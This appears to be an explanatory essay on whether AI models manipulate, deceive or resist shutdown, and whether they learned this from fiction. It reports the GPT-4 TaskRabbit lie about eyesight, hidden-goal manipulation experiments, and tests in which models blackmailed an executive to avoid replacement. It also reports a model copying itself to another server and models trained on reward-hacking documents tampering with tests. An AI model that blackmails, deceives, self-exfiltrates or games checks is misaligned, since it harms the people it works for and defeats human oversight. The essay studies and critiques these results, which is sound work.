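An AI system could be very good at persuasion and use the ability only when someone asked it to. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models from four leading companies to argue for or against particular policies, and the models complied in every conversation. The Omegas in *Life 3.0* would have had no trouble getting current models to write political arguments for them.

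Harari's story about GPT-4 is the one most often told to show that a model will manipulate people on its own initiative. In it, GPT-4 told a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight. The essay in Quanta Magazine pointed out that Harari left out the researchers' help. Transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, show that the researchers gave the model a credit card and, when it got off track, supplied the reasoning that it couldn't solve the visual puzzles but the worker could.

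The essay also gives little weight to the excuse about eyesight. The internet is full of complaints about these puzzles from people with impaired vision, so a model trained on that text would naturally produce one. That explains where the excuse came from, but the worker still believed it. It was deception in the strict sense only if GPT-4 had some purpose in making the excuse, which is hard to establish for a machine. The essay's author later hired a TaskRabbit worker herself, to fill in the contact form on Harari's website. He phoned her first to make sure she wasn't an AI, which was sensible but is a less reliable check now that chatbots can talk.

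Google DeepMind's work on measuring manipulation also shows how often a model with a goal uses manipulative techniques. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, investments or health supplements. Most participants talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which was secretly promoting one option. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative techniques, while others had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

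In the policy conversations, 30 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had been told to use them. Without that instruction, about 9 per cent did, and appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common techniques. Manipulation didn't make the model noticeably better at changing people's minds about policy. It helped more in the other two subjects, where it made the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. In Ex Machina, Ava might have persuaded Caleb nearly as well by telling him the truth about Nathan.

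The tests that most resemble a film came from Anthropic in 2025. The company gave models from several developers a goal and control of the email system at an invented firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down or replace it, and that he was having an affair. Many of the models, including Anthropic's own, wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his plans. This is coercion rather than manipulation, so the closest fictional parallel is Maeve threatening Sylvester in *Westworld*.

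Critics answer that the researchers staged the whole scenario: they invented the affair, put the evidence where the model would find it and left it few other ways to protect its goal. Quanta Magazine raises a similar objection to another test, by Apollo Research. Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and he concluded that it really didn't want researchers to shut it down. But the researchers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "Nothing else matters", and had given it a company email explaining how it might copy itself.

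The objection is much stronger against Hinton's conclusion than against the tests. A model that follows an order to pursue a goal at any cost hasn't shown that it cares about its own survival. But in the blackmail tests, the models used threats to pursue their goals even though nobody had told them to threaten anyone. If a manager tells a salesman to hit his target whatever it takes and leaves a customer's signature lying about, the manager is partly to blame when the salesman forges it, but he has still learned something about the salesman. Real users also give careless orders, and real company email contains plenty of secrets.

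Anthropic said it had seen no such blackmail outside its tests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is sceptical of most frightening stories about AI, but she told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

Hinton and Mitchell also disagree about why a model would resist. Hinton repeats Bostrom's argument that an agent has to stay in existence to achieve its goal. Mitchell replies that a person who has agreed to fetch you a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them. Her example shows that having a goal needn't make an agent ruthless. But people have many other goals and a conscience to restrain them, while the model in the Apollo test was told to care about nothing but its goal.

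### Did the models learn it from the stories?

A simpler explanation for the blackmail is that the models were doing what AIs do in stories. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including scripts, film reviews, forum threads about the AI-box experiment and essays on why a superintelligence would want to escape. That text contains many versions of what happens after an AI discovers that someone is about to switch it off. Companies train their models further to act as helpful assistants, but that training may not cover such an unusual situation.

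Anthropic has come to favour this explanation. In 2025 it reported that an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model had picked up some of the behaviour of a deceptive AI from training data that included transcripts from one of the company's earlier experiments. In May 2026 it said it believed the blackmail had originally come from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. The researcher Alex Turner had warned of this in a 2025 essay on what he called self-fulfilling misalignment, in which people's predictions that AI will behave badly teach it to do so.

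Experiments suggest that text about AI misbehaviour affects the models trained on it. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. One set described Claude as often doing this, and the other as never doing it. None of the documents showed how to cheat. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and some tampered with the tests meant to check their work. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst of this behaviour.

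For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect in the other direction, cutting the share of harmful choices from 45 per cent to 9. Later training to be a helpful assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them. Anthropic has reported that its own models also behaved better after training on documents about the principles they should follow and on fiction about AIs that act admirably.

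These experiments make it plausible that what people write about AI affects how AI behaves, but they don't show that *Ex Machina* or *Life 3.0* taught a model to blackmail anyone. The researchers varied large collections of artificial documents, not films or novels, and much of the real text about dangerous AI consists of arguments and news reports. They also didn't test whether stories about charming machines make a model more charming.

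If stories about rebellious machines make AI models more likely to resort to blackmail, the blackmail tests are weaker evidence for those stories than they seem. Suppose a model would resort to blackmail 90 per cent of the time if Bostrom is right that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown. If he is wrong, a model that has never read about rebellious machines might do so 10 per cent of the time, so seeing blackmail would multiply the odds that he is right by nine. But a model that has read hundreds of such stories might do so 60 per cent of the time even if he is wrong, and then seeing blackmail would multiply the odds by only one and a half. The figures are invented, but the point holds for any similar ones.

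A model's threat against an executive is just as dangerous if the model got the idea from a film, but where the idea came from affects how to address the problem. If models mostly imitate what they have read, better training text should improve their behavior, and the early results are encouraging. If Bostrom's argument is also right, the problem could return in more capable systems, which could work out for themselves why they should avoid being switched off, even after reading many stories about kind robots. A model that had never encountered the idea of a rebellious machine would be a much better test of his argument, but people have written about such machines for so long that it would be difficult to remove every trace from the training text.
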